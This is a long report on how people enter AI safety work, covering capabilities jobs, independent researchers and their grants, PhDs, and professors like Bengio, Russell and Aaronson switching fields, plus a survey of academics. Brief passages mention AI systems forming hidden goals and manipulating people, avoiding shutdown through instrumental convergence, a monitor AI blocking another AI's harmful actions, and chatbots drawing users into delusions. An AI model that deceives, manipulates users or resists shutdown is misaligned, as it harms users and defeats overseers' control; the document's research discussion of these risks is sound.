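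But an engineer can learn most of these skills without helping to build the most advanced models. Bajgar learned on the job at IBM, Brown came from web startups, and Ziegler prepared at home. 80,000 Hours says that a large technology company or a promising startup is a good place to become a strong software engineer. A leading AI company can better teach how its own systems work, but that knowledge matters much more for implementation than for most other safety jobs.

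A second argument is that engineers who care about safety can influence a company from within. Ziegler said in 2018 that the more people at OpenAI who thought about safety, the better, and that colleagues across the company respected its safety team. But he thought working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson was more sceptical. She said that "simply standing nearby and caring" would achieve nothing in particular, but that someone who understood how organisations make decisions and rose to a senior position could do a lot of good.

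Later events at OpenAI support her scepticism. Saunders testified that the leaders and many key researchers of its Superalignment team resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, and that the team no longer existed. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Both accounts come from people who had resigned, and colleagues who stayed may have thought they were getting more done. Still, if a team whose whole job was safety could not get enough resources, an engineer on a product team would probably have had even less influence.

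However, working at an AI company can give people influence after they leave. Saunders could tell senators about OpenAI's security because he had seen it. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, wrote to California's governor about OpenAI's opposition to a state safety bill. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*, the two said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly. This influence depends on being willing to leave, and it is hard to plan a career around it.

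The main argument against working on capabilities first is that the work itself may increase the danger. Even research meant to improve safety can do this. In 2026 a METR researcher announced that he was joining OpenAI to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. He hoped to warn the world if it was about to happen. Several people replied that a good model of the process would show OpenAI how to speed it up.

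One critic, who had worked at OpenAI, thought the greater risk was that the research would persuade sceptical colleagues to take self-improvement seriously and then race harder. He reported that a senior Anthropic employee thought the company would move about twice as fast if all its staff believed in what they were building. That is a second-hand guess, but it points to a problem with trying to influence companies from within, because convincing colleagues that AI will soon be extremely powerful may not make them more cautious.

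The METR researcher partly agreed. He said his work could easily do more harm than good if his team could not publish anything meaningful within four to six months, in which case he would probably quit or change teams. He also thought that the average research engineer who wanted to do the most good should choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic. His view deserves some weight because he was about to make the opposite choice, though he was also praising an employer he had liked.

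Olsson's career shows that switching is possible, but there is less evidence on how many people take a capabilities job intending to switch and never do. Finding out would require following engineers from the day they joined an AI company, including those who stayed in capabilities, and nobody seems to have done this.

Money is one reason to stay in industry. 80,000 Hours says even small safety organisations pay competitive wages, so an engineer who moves may not lose much salary, but shares in a fast-growing AI company are harder to give up. In an open letter, Saunders and other current and former employees asked AI companies not to punish critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", which suggests that some staff feared losing money if they spoke out.

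People can also change their minds about an employer after years there. Jacob Coxon did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he did not think the company and its competitors were acting responsibly.

An engineer who can get a safety job now should probably take it, because the skills gained elsewhere are unlikely to be worth the delay and the possible harm. For someone who can't, an ordinary software job teaches most of the same things with less risk. A capabilities job makes most sense for an engineer who wants to implement safety measures at the same company and has decided in advance when to move or leave. The METR researcher drafted a list of conditions under which he should quit and considered asking friends to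 hold him to it, but thought this would be difficult in practice.

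## Self-taught and independent researchers

Some people begin AI safety research on their own, publish it online and then ask a funder to pay for more. They live on grants, savings or another job. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents were working this way.

### From data science to a research grant

John Wentworth knew about AI safety in college but paid it little attention. He then worked as a data scientist for five years. During that time he became deeply interested in what makes something an agent that pursues goals, though at first he wasn't thinking about AI.

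In late 2018 he left his job at a startup. Around the same time, MIRI researchers published *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Parts of it closely resembled his private work. He tried a few things over the next year before settling on alignment and agency. In 2019 he attended MIRI's summer programme, and that November the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave him $30,000.

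Nonlinear, the organisation behind the eleven interviews from about 2022, dates the programme and the grant to 2018. But Wentworth (2021) says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that his first grant came in late 2019. Habryka (2019), the fund manager who explained the decision, lists it among the November 2019 grants.

The money was for Wentworth's work on a theory of abstraction. A few facts about a complicated system are often enough to predict its effects elsewhere. For example, an engineer can work with the temperature and pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is. He wanted a general theory of such summaries and planned to check it against real systems as he went.

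Habryka said one of the main reasons for the grant was that Wentworth had been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, where leading researchers replied in detail. Habryka also cited the research directions Wentworth had proposed at the summer programme, which had excited MIRI researchers, and strong recommendations from several alignment researchers.

More LTFF grants followed, and in 2021 Wentworth, then 29, expected to make about $90,000. He was still working independently on abstraction when Filan interviewed him the next spring (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022). He never went to graduate school, although he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He skipped the introductory course and the junior job, but he did do the competitive summer programme, after five years in another occupation.

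### A physicist who published first

Steven Byrnes has a physics PhD from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in universities and industry, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Steven Byrnes*. He took up AI alignment as a hobby in about March 2019. At first he hoped only to learn enough to write helpful comments on other people's posts.

His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He blogged about different ones for roughly a year before he applied to the LTFF. He wanted a grant because he couldn't join a safety organisation without moving to another city. The fund rejected him and told him what was missing, but with a full-time job and children, he struggled to find time to follow the advice. Meanwhile his application reached other funders, and one offered him a grant a few months later.

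Byrnes announced that a grant from Beth Barnes and a donor lottery would let him work on safety full-time for a year. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them chooses where it goes. Byrnes planned to study how the human brain works and what this implies for AI safety. He later told the podcaster Gus Docker that he had taught himself neuroscience for this purpose. He said that he received the grant in about 2021 and that the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, hired him in about 2022. He was still there at the time of the interview, doing mostly independent research.

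Wentworth left his job about a year before his first grant, while Byrnes waited until he had funding. Byrnes took less financial risk but had to do his early research in what he called "little bits of time squeezed between work and kids".

It is too early to tell how well this works for more recent entrants. Karim Abdul Aal, who had spent his career on hiring and organisations, was trying to move into AI safety in 2026. He read widely, joined the field's forums and wrote a first substantial piece on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control to AI bit by bit. He wanted to bring more than his CV. Another recent entrant, a software engineer who studied in South Africa, is drafting a paper on whether one AI agent can distract others from their tasks. Two follow-up experiments need more computing power than the engineer has, a problem Wentworth did not face in his mathematical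 work.

### From self-study to a grant

Wentworth wrote his guide mainly for people who already had graduate-level technical skills, with or without a PhD. He advised them to read enough existing work to learn the field's vocabulary and avoid repeating failed approaches. They should then answer two questions he took from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He thought the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field was having no answer, and guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers got funding.

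He also recommends using knowledge that other safety researchers lack. His own work drew on biology, economics and statistical physics. Someone who knows only programming and some machine learning, and reads the same blogs as everyone else, will often find that someone else has already had their idea.

Wentworth's argument partly supports recruiting older people. He thought the field had relied on undergraduates because they had no other career to leave and would accept low pay, even though much alignment research benefits from broad knowledge that takes years to build. He believed that by 2021, grants could pay many postdoctoral researchers and part-time lecturers more than their universities did. One commenter on his guide, a 50-year-old independent researcher, had never read the rationalist essays Wentworth recommended and did not plan to.

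The next step is to publish a plan and the reasoning behind it. Wentworth summarises Habryka's view that an applicant usually needs an application that clearly shows they understand the problem, a reference from somebody the fund managers trust, or online work that shows the same understanding. Few people can write such an application and newcomers rarely have such a reference, so he expected most newcomers to rely on their online writing. Once they had published it, the application took about a day and the decision about a month.

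The fund's decisions suggest that references mattered more than this advice implies. In the round that included Wentworth, the LTFF funded five individuals to do AI safety research or prepare for it. Habryka cites favourable opinions from other researchers for all five, but public writing only for Wentworth. Joe Collman, for example, received $10,000 for a project with the researcher David Krueger, based mostly on referrals and testimonials.

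In a 2019 forum discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one user pointed out that most of the independent safety researchers funded in the previous two rounds had little or no online presence. The user would rather have funded people who wrote good posts, such as Wentworth and Byrnes. A fund manager replied that he too was most excited about such people, but that few of them had applied. Some grants had come about because a colleague had gone out and met people interested in alignment.

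### What the grants pay

The five grants in November 2019 ranged from $10,000 to $43,000. The largest was meant to fund a year for Vojtěch Kovařík, who had done research in mathematics and game theory, to visit safety organisations and try out research directions. Later grants could be shorter. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised list of borderline applications, includes a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception in AI.

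Over its lifetime, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the organisation that housed it. The average grant was about $42,000, though this figure includes grants to organisations and for causes other than AI safety.

Grant acceptance rates have varied a lot. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, excluding those its managers rejected at first sight (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). Its rate for 2023 was 19.3%, according to Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled page *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*. If the 2023 figure includes immediate rejections, the fall was smaller than it looks. ACX Grants, which supports many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications (6%) in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

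In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it. The fund's announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that they had other work they considered more valuable and that other funders had started to make similar grants. It also mentions that grants to individuals were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, and about $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

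Individuals could apply to at least three newer programmes in 2026:

| Programme | Size of grants | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | Three reviewers, with mostly public applications |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | Open applications at any time |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | Donors choose whose recommendations to follow, every three months |

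The first of these considers career changers based on their past work, and successful applicants must publish quarterly updates. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, advised a volunteer with a full-time job to ask for enough money to leave it, for example $30,000 for six months.

Habryka, who helped judge Wentworth's application in 2019, still helps decide who gets money, now through his new platform, Lightcone Commons. He expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. Applicants describe their current work, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and add some practical details. Applicants in Russia or India may be unable to receive funding, because Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money there.

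There is more money than in 2019, but a newcomer still has to convince someone that their work is good. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a case for letting more people make grants on donors' behalf, warns that the field may struggle to match its growing funds to the right researchers. One participant in the discussion of the grantmaking.ai round thought there was already too much funding and not enough great applicants. The new funds are also untested. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a successor with a different team and scope.

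Not all money for "independent" research goes to people working alone. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute oversees (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses "independent" mainly to mean independent of the leading AI companies.

### Public writing as a credential

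A good forum post can partly substitute for a degree, because a funder can read it and judge the author's thinking directly. Posts also take less time to write than papers and reach other safety researchers quickly, which suits a field that often does not wait for academic journals. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes how someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers.

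A post is useful as a credential only if someone competent reads it. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. An author who hears nothing can't tell whether the idea was bad or nobody looked at it. Wentworth suggests writing to researchers directly to ask for comments, which improves the odds of getting them.

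Writing in public may not produce references either. One person in the 2019 discussion had applied to the LTFF without any because they knew few people in the research community. They suspected that people who post online are slightly more isolated than average, since others can get feedback from colleagues. If so, the people who most need writing to make up for a lack of contacts are also the least likely to have someone who will vouch for them. *Grantmaking*, a programme run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, would exclude those without such a contact because it considers only researchers nominated by established experts.

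The system also favours people who write fluently. Wentworth tells applicants to begin with examples and explain their ideas intuitively, because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. This is good advice, but it means a mediocre idea explained well may attract more attention than a better one explained poorly. Public comments on applications could add to the problem. One commenter on the grantmaking.ai round worried that reviewers would give too much weight to the first few comments or to familiar names, and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately first.

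AI writing assistants probably make polished prose a weaker sign of ability, since almost anyone can now produce it. They may also mislead the researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's announcement of its 2025 grants, a few rejected applicants were suffering from "LLM psychosis", meaning that conversations with a chatbot had drawn them into delusions. A colleague or supervisor might notice this early, but an independent researcher may not have either. It is much less clear whether AI research assistants help lone researchers enough to make up for these problems.

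### Working alone

Wentworth calls independent research "an awesome job" and likes choosing his own problems. Others have found it much harder. In a survey of MATS alumni, one described it as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they had met through the fellowship had made a huge difference. Independent researchers have to find peers and mentors without help. In the survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had been the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said this of mentorship.

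Short grants add another strain, because researchers have to start looking for the next grant before finishing the work that might justify it. This was too stressful for the MATS alumnus who had spent years applying for safety jobs. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get a quick answer may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, since they "need to eat and keep the lights on".

A grant can also be too small to help. The volunteer who wrote to Brooks said $5,000 would make no difference, but they would leave their job for research if enough funders together promised to support them. They were in no hurry, because their salary let them think without having to produce something impressive right away.

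Some people need funding to gain the skills that would persuade a funder to support them. *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now* is by a researcher with a computer science degree who listed mathematical knowledge, ability and stamina among their limitations. They considered funding the only real bottleneck, because full-time work would let them deal with the rest. They may have been right, but a grantmaker comparing them with Byrnes would be weighing a plan against a year of published research.

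One reader of Wentworth's guide worried that it would appeal to people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher but can't afford the risk. The reader had once been such a person, and advised others to look after their finances first. Publishing in one's spare time, as Byrnes did, is slower but lets people find out whether they are good at research before they give up a salary.

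### Whether to do a PhD instead

Gleave (2024) argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that many newcomers who choose independent research would learn more from a doctorate. His advice is for people who want to become research leads, and he does not think most safety jobs need a PhD. Gleave was an LTFF manager in 2021, so he had seen independent research from a funder's perspective.

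Gleave's argument is mainly about feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, and a lone researcher may discover only then that it was a dead end. An experienced supervisor can often see this as soon as a student proposes it. A student who brings one idea to a meeting each week could get an expert opinion on about 50 in a year, while a person testing them alone might get through two. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. He accepts that working alone is less of a disadvantage in areas where experiments give quick answers, such as research on the inner workings of AI models.

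A PhD also provides three to five years of funding, which is far more secure than a series of six-month grants. But Gleave warns that a PhD won't teach students to judge whether their research matters for safety, and that many students become depressed or anxious and have little support. He suspects that independent researchers may fare just as badly.

One commenter objected that many PhD programmes teach bad methods, encourage obscure writing and sometimes reward fraud. They thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD with a supervisor who lacks integrity. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors but thought the conclusion went too far. He argued that even a mediocre programme teaches people to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment several times and report how uncertain the result is. He said that research by safety newcomers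 without a PhD or close mentoring often omits these steps.

Gleave concedes that universities may simply admit people who would have become good researchers anyway. He bases his argument mostly on personal experience, and settling the question would require comparing similar people who did and didn't do a PhD.

Others argued about where researchers could get this training. One commenter believed that only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Another was willing to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. A third had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree and was regularly mentored by a manager there, but warned that this was unusual. Employers had valued a PhD more in 2018. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike recommended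 a machine-learning PhD because DeepMind's safety team most needed people with that training.

The most serious objection to a PhD is the time it takes. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, so someone starting in autumn 2026 would be ready in about 2031. He admits that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, but says the case for a PhD is much stronger for someone who expects it to take ten.

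A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* calculated that if a PhD made someone's research three times as valuable, they would achieve 1.5 times as much even with only half the time to do it. The threefold improvement is a guess, and with half the time, they would achieve less if the true figure were below two. Another commenter pointed out that students can do safety research during the PhD, as Stephen Casper did, so they lose much less time.

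The careers of Wentworth and Byrnes give only limited support to either side. Byrnes had a PhD in physics and had worked as a scientist for years before he published anything on AI. Wentworth had no PhD, but he had unusually advanced undergraduate training and several years of technical work. Someone with a similar background can reasonably apply for a small grant and see how the work goes. A recent graduate who has never done a research project should probably look for a mentor first, at a university, on a fellowship or in a job.

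## Professors who redirected their research

Unlike an independent researcher, a professor who takes up AI safety already has a salary, colleagues, and years of practice at choosing research problems. Changing subject can still be hard, because a professor has students to supervise, grants for the old topic and a reputation built on it. The best-documented cases are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin. All three bypassed the staged funnel, but they moved at different times and gave up different amounts of their earlier work.

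### Yoshua Bengio before ChatGPT

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and helped develop deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, is the fullest account of how he changed his mind.

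For most of his career, Yoshua Bengio looked for a few simple principles that might explain intelligence. He gave little thought to misuse, because his systems were so far from human ability. When companies began to use deep learning widely in the 2010s, he took more interest in its effects on society. He worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and then led an international working group on the same subject. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, but he thought losing control of AI was a problem for the distant future.

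Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that he had encountered arguments about the risks of AI for more than a decade, partly through his former student David Krueger. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its case that machines might pursue aims people had not intended. But he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and to bring great benefits along the way. He also thought it would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet. So he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

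Bengio heard the arguments for working on AI safety from a respected colleague and from his own student, but his research stayed the same for years. Introductory courses, by contrast, rely on some people changing direction once they hear the arguments.

### From ChatGPT to a new research programme

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. Some of its answers were incoherent, which suggested that the system was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed and decided that the best AI systems had more or less mastered language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training.

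This challenged Bengio's argument, made in several papers, that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks lacked. He had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. If larger models were already starting to reason this way, and his method might provide what they still lacked, human-level AI could be near. He changed his estimate for its arrival to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

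In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, a few weeks before Hinton left Google to warn about AI. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Time reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio thinks the main obstacle was psychological. People want to believe their work does good, so they find reasons not to consider that it might be dangerous. In the essay he writes about his 20-month-old grandchild and says some days he wishes he could brush the whole subject away. He told Wiblin that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome an emotion, and that love for his children finally outweighed his wish to feel good about his research.

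A BBC headline of 31 May 2023 went further and said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He replied in the essay that he had never said this to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful. He was asking whether the current direction of his research, towards human-level AI, still fitted his values. This narrower doubt helps explain why he stayed in AI research and chose a different problem.

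Bengio gave this explanation afterwards, and it may overstate the role of emotion. Cutting his estimate from centuries to 20 years or less gave him good reason to change plans, whatever he felt. Wiblin also pointed out that sceptics explain away his own views in the same way, by saying that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that each argument against precaution needs a proper answer, and that he might be wrong.

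His public work changed before his research did. In 2023 he testified to the US Senate and wrote about AI policy, but Time reported that he still only planned to move towards technical safety research. In 2024 he and 24 co-authors, including Hinton, Russell and Krueger, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific evidence review that governments requested after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

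In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He called it the result of a scientific direction he took in 2023 (Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero*). It started with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million, and he was spending all his time on its main project or on policy.

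### Scientist AI

That project, Scientist AI, would train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of, and Bengio believes both steps can leave a model with hidden goals. Scientist AI's training data would separate "someone said X" from "X is true", so if many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should infer that they hold a false belief. Training would never reward the model for the consequences of its answers, which removes a reason to manipulate anyone. Wiblin compared it to a weather model, which predicts rain without wanting it to rain. It would first be used as a guardrail, estimating the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

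In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops goals of its own, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The argument also rests on assumptions that LawZero still has to test.

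One way to test them is to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. LawZero also plans to retrain existing open models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. NVIDIA donated computing resources for the project in July 2026, but Bengio says a model that could rival the best commercial systems would cost billions.

Some readers of the Wiblin interview doubted that Scientist AI would matter even if it worked. One argued that an army whose AI aims and shoots would probably beat an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim. Another expected most people to ask Scientist AI how to build a superintelligence, without asking whether this was safe. Bengio answers the first objection by proposing to turn the predictor into an agent, but his safety argument does not yet cover that step.

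Bengio is much more hopeful than his critics. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risks agree. LawZero has yet to show that the method works at scale.

### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, and its first edition, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Quanta Magazine, in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that people in AI did not seem to be thinking about this much, probably because success was so far away. He continued with other research for most of the two decades after the first edition. Time's *Stuart Russell* dates his preoccupation with the question to about 2013.

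The technical idea came to Stuart Russell on the Paris Metro while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* places this in the winter of 2014, when he was on sabbatical. It struck him that AI ought to improve human experience, but that AI systems have no information about what a good experience is.

Most AI systems pursue an objective that a person has given them. Russell came to think this was dangerous, because people are bad at stating what they want. He turned to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior. For example, a household robot that sees its owner get up and make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee in the morning. If the machine remains uncertain about what people want, it has a reason to ask before acting and to let them switch it off.

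Russell had studied how machines make decisions since his doctorate in the 1980s, so he could use much of what he already knew. He also seems to have found the change easier to accept than Bengio did. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that it was no great shock that his own field might endanger humanity, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

Sudden progress did play some part. When Quanta interviewed him in 2015, he was impressed by a system that had learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score, and rapid advances had made his old concerns more urgent. That January, he drafted an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for money that Elon Musk had given for such work.

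In 2016 Russell founded CHAI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550 over five years. According to the foundation's notes on the grant, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years, and most of the total was already committed or soon would be. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

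Even the new grant, about $1.1 million a year, covered only part of the plan. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had also applied for a large government grant, but Open Philanthropy expected strong competition for it and did not wait for the result.

The money allowed other people to work on the subject. Seven more professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, joined as co-investigators or collaborators, and students such as Alex Turner later came as interns. Russell still directs CHAI. In *Progress Report* (2023), he and his staff wrote that the center depended on gifts from independent donors.

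### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson made a smaller commitment at first. He works on quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, he announced in his blog post *OpenAI!* that he would take a year's leave to study the theory of AI safety at OpenAI.

Readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a question he might be able to answer and an unusual angle on it. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

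Aaronson had known about the people who worried about AI risk since around 2005 but had kept away from them because, even if they were right, he could not see anything useful to do. In a 2023 talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, he argued that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory so that researchers can find out when they are wrong, and that until very recently alignment had neither. By 2022 he could test ideas on systems such as GPT-3, and other researchers had begun to develop some theory.

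Some people criticised him for waiting until the subject was respectable. He accepted the criticism, and said he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded for decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He acknowledged that this might be a self-serving excuse.

During the leave, Aaronson worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre, students and postdocs. He could not teach his introductory quantum course that year, and said he hesitated most because of the students who had been counting on it.

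Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years instead of one. His best-known project there was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that marks text as written by a model. OpenAI never used the watermark, partly because the company feared losing customers, though Aaronson says Google DeepMind later adopted something very similar.

He had planned to return to quantum computing full-time but did so only in part. In spring 2025 he announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that Open Philanthropy would fund a group in Texas to work on mathematical problems in alignment. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. Two doctoral students and several undergraduates had already started. His university home page lists a course on quantum information in spring 2026 and one on alignment theory that autumn.

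### What a professorship makes easier and harder

Tenure gives a professor a permanent job and wide freedom to choose a topic. Bengio and Russell needed nobody's approval to change subject, whereas Turner, who changed subject as a doctoral student, had to find a new supervisor. All three kept their university posts, so unlike Wentworth, they never had to live on savings while waiting for a first grant.

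Existing students limit a professor's freedom to change topics, because a supervisor who switches halfway through a student's doctorate still has to help the student finish. Four of Aaronson's doctoral students graduated between May and August 2023, around the end of his first year at OpenAI, which helps explain why he could not leave his old work entirely.

Students can also move into AI safety before their professors. Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught at MIT, left quantum computing years earlier and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Aaronson said he was now following his own student. Bengio had learned about the risks from Krueger. Younger researchers probably find it easier to change fields because they have no laboratory to run and less reputation to lose.

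Research grants usually pay for a particular project, so a new subject tends to need new money. More funding is available than in 2016. The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round and chose 60. AISI puts the fund's total at £27 million. Not all the applicants were professors, but fewer than one in thirteen applications succeeded, so an academic who already has a grant for something else would take a risk by switching. Aaronson, however, had money for alignment in 2025, while cuts at the US National Science Foundation threatened his funding for quantum computing.

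Fame makes it easier to raise money. Bengio had $30 million for LawZero at its launch, whereas Byrnes had to blog for a year before anyone would pay him to do research full-time. But it also makes people suspicious. Some of Aaronson's critics thought OpenAI might want his name more than his research, and he said he could not prove them wrong.

Professors may know very little about safety when they start. Aaronson, then 41, spent a week in California carrying a stack of safety papers everywhere he went. When a reader suggested that AI was a young person's game, he replied that he would be applying the same complexity theory to a new subject, not writing machine-learning code. Bengio still designs ways to train neural networks, and Russell still studies how machines make decisions. All three changed their research questions far more than their methods. An academic whose methods have no obvious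 use in safety would have a harder time.

One risk of this approach is that researchers may pick safety problems because they suit their existing tools. A commenter on Aaronson's 2025 announcement worried that theorists were shaping their work to look important as practical AI advanced quickly. Aaronson answered that theoretical computer science had supplied the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether it could help with AI safety too.

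The three careers are a poor guide to what an ordinary lecturer could do, because all three men were well known before they changed subject. Less famous academics rarely publish an account of why they moved. Some may move gradually, by joining a group alongside their usual work, which is a much smaller commitment than redirecting a laboratory. At the University of Texas, a group called AHOI, which Open Philanthropy supports, lists 13 faculty members, including philosophers, linguists and an economist (UT Austin). The list does not show when they took up the subject or what they gave up for it.

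### Why most academics do not switch

Many academics think AI risks deserve attention but work on something else. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering, two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 77% (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 9% described themselves as safety researchers, and most of those came from a safety fellowship that Field had deliberately contacted.

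Most respondents also knew little about safety research. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. In the full results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

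The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
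| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The academics' answers suggest that many accept the problem in principle but doubt that it is urgent, much as Bengio did in 2019. The sample is small, with no more than ten safety researchers. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

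Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that we can always turn an AI off (a correlation of −0.30), but knowing about it had almost no relation to thinking that researchers should be concerned (0.09). Field also gave each person one of four short texts to read, including one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people were left by then, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, teaching academics the vocabulary of AI safety may not be enough to change what they work on.

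The sceptics' most common reason is that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. In the survey, 42% agreed with this, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. One respondent complained that people who warn about AI extrapolate trends as if they never level off. In slides on his colleagues' objections, Russell asks when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. The comparison works only if something dangerous is coming, which the sceptics dispute. Field published the results in January 2025, and AI has advanced so much since then that fewer academics might give this reason today.

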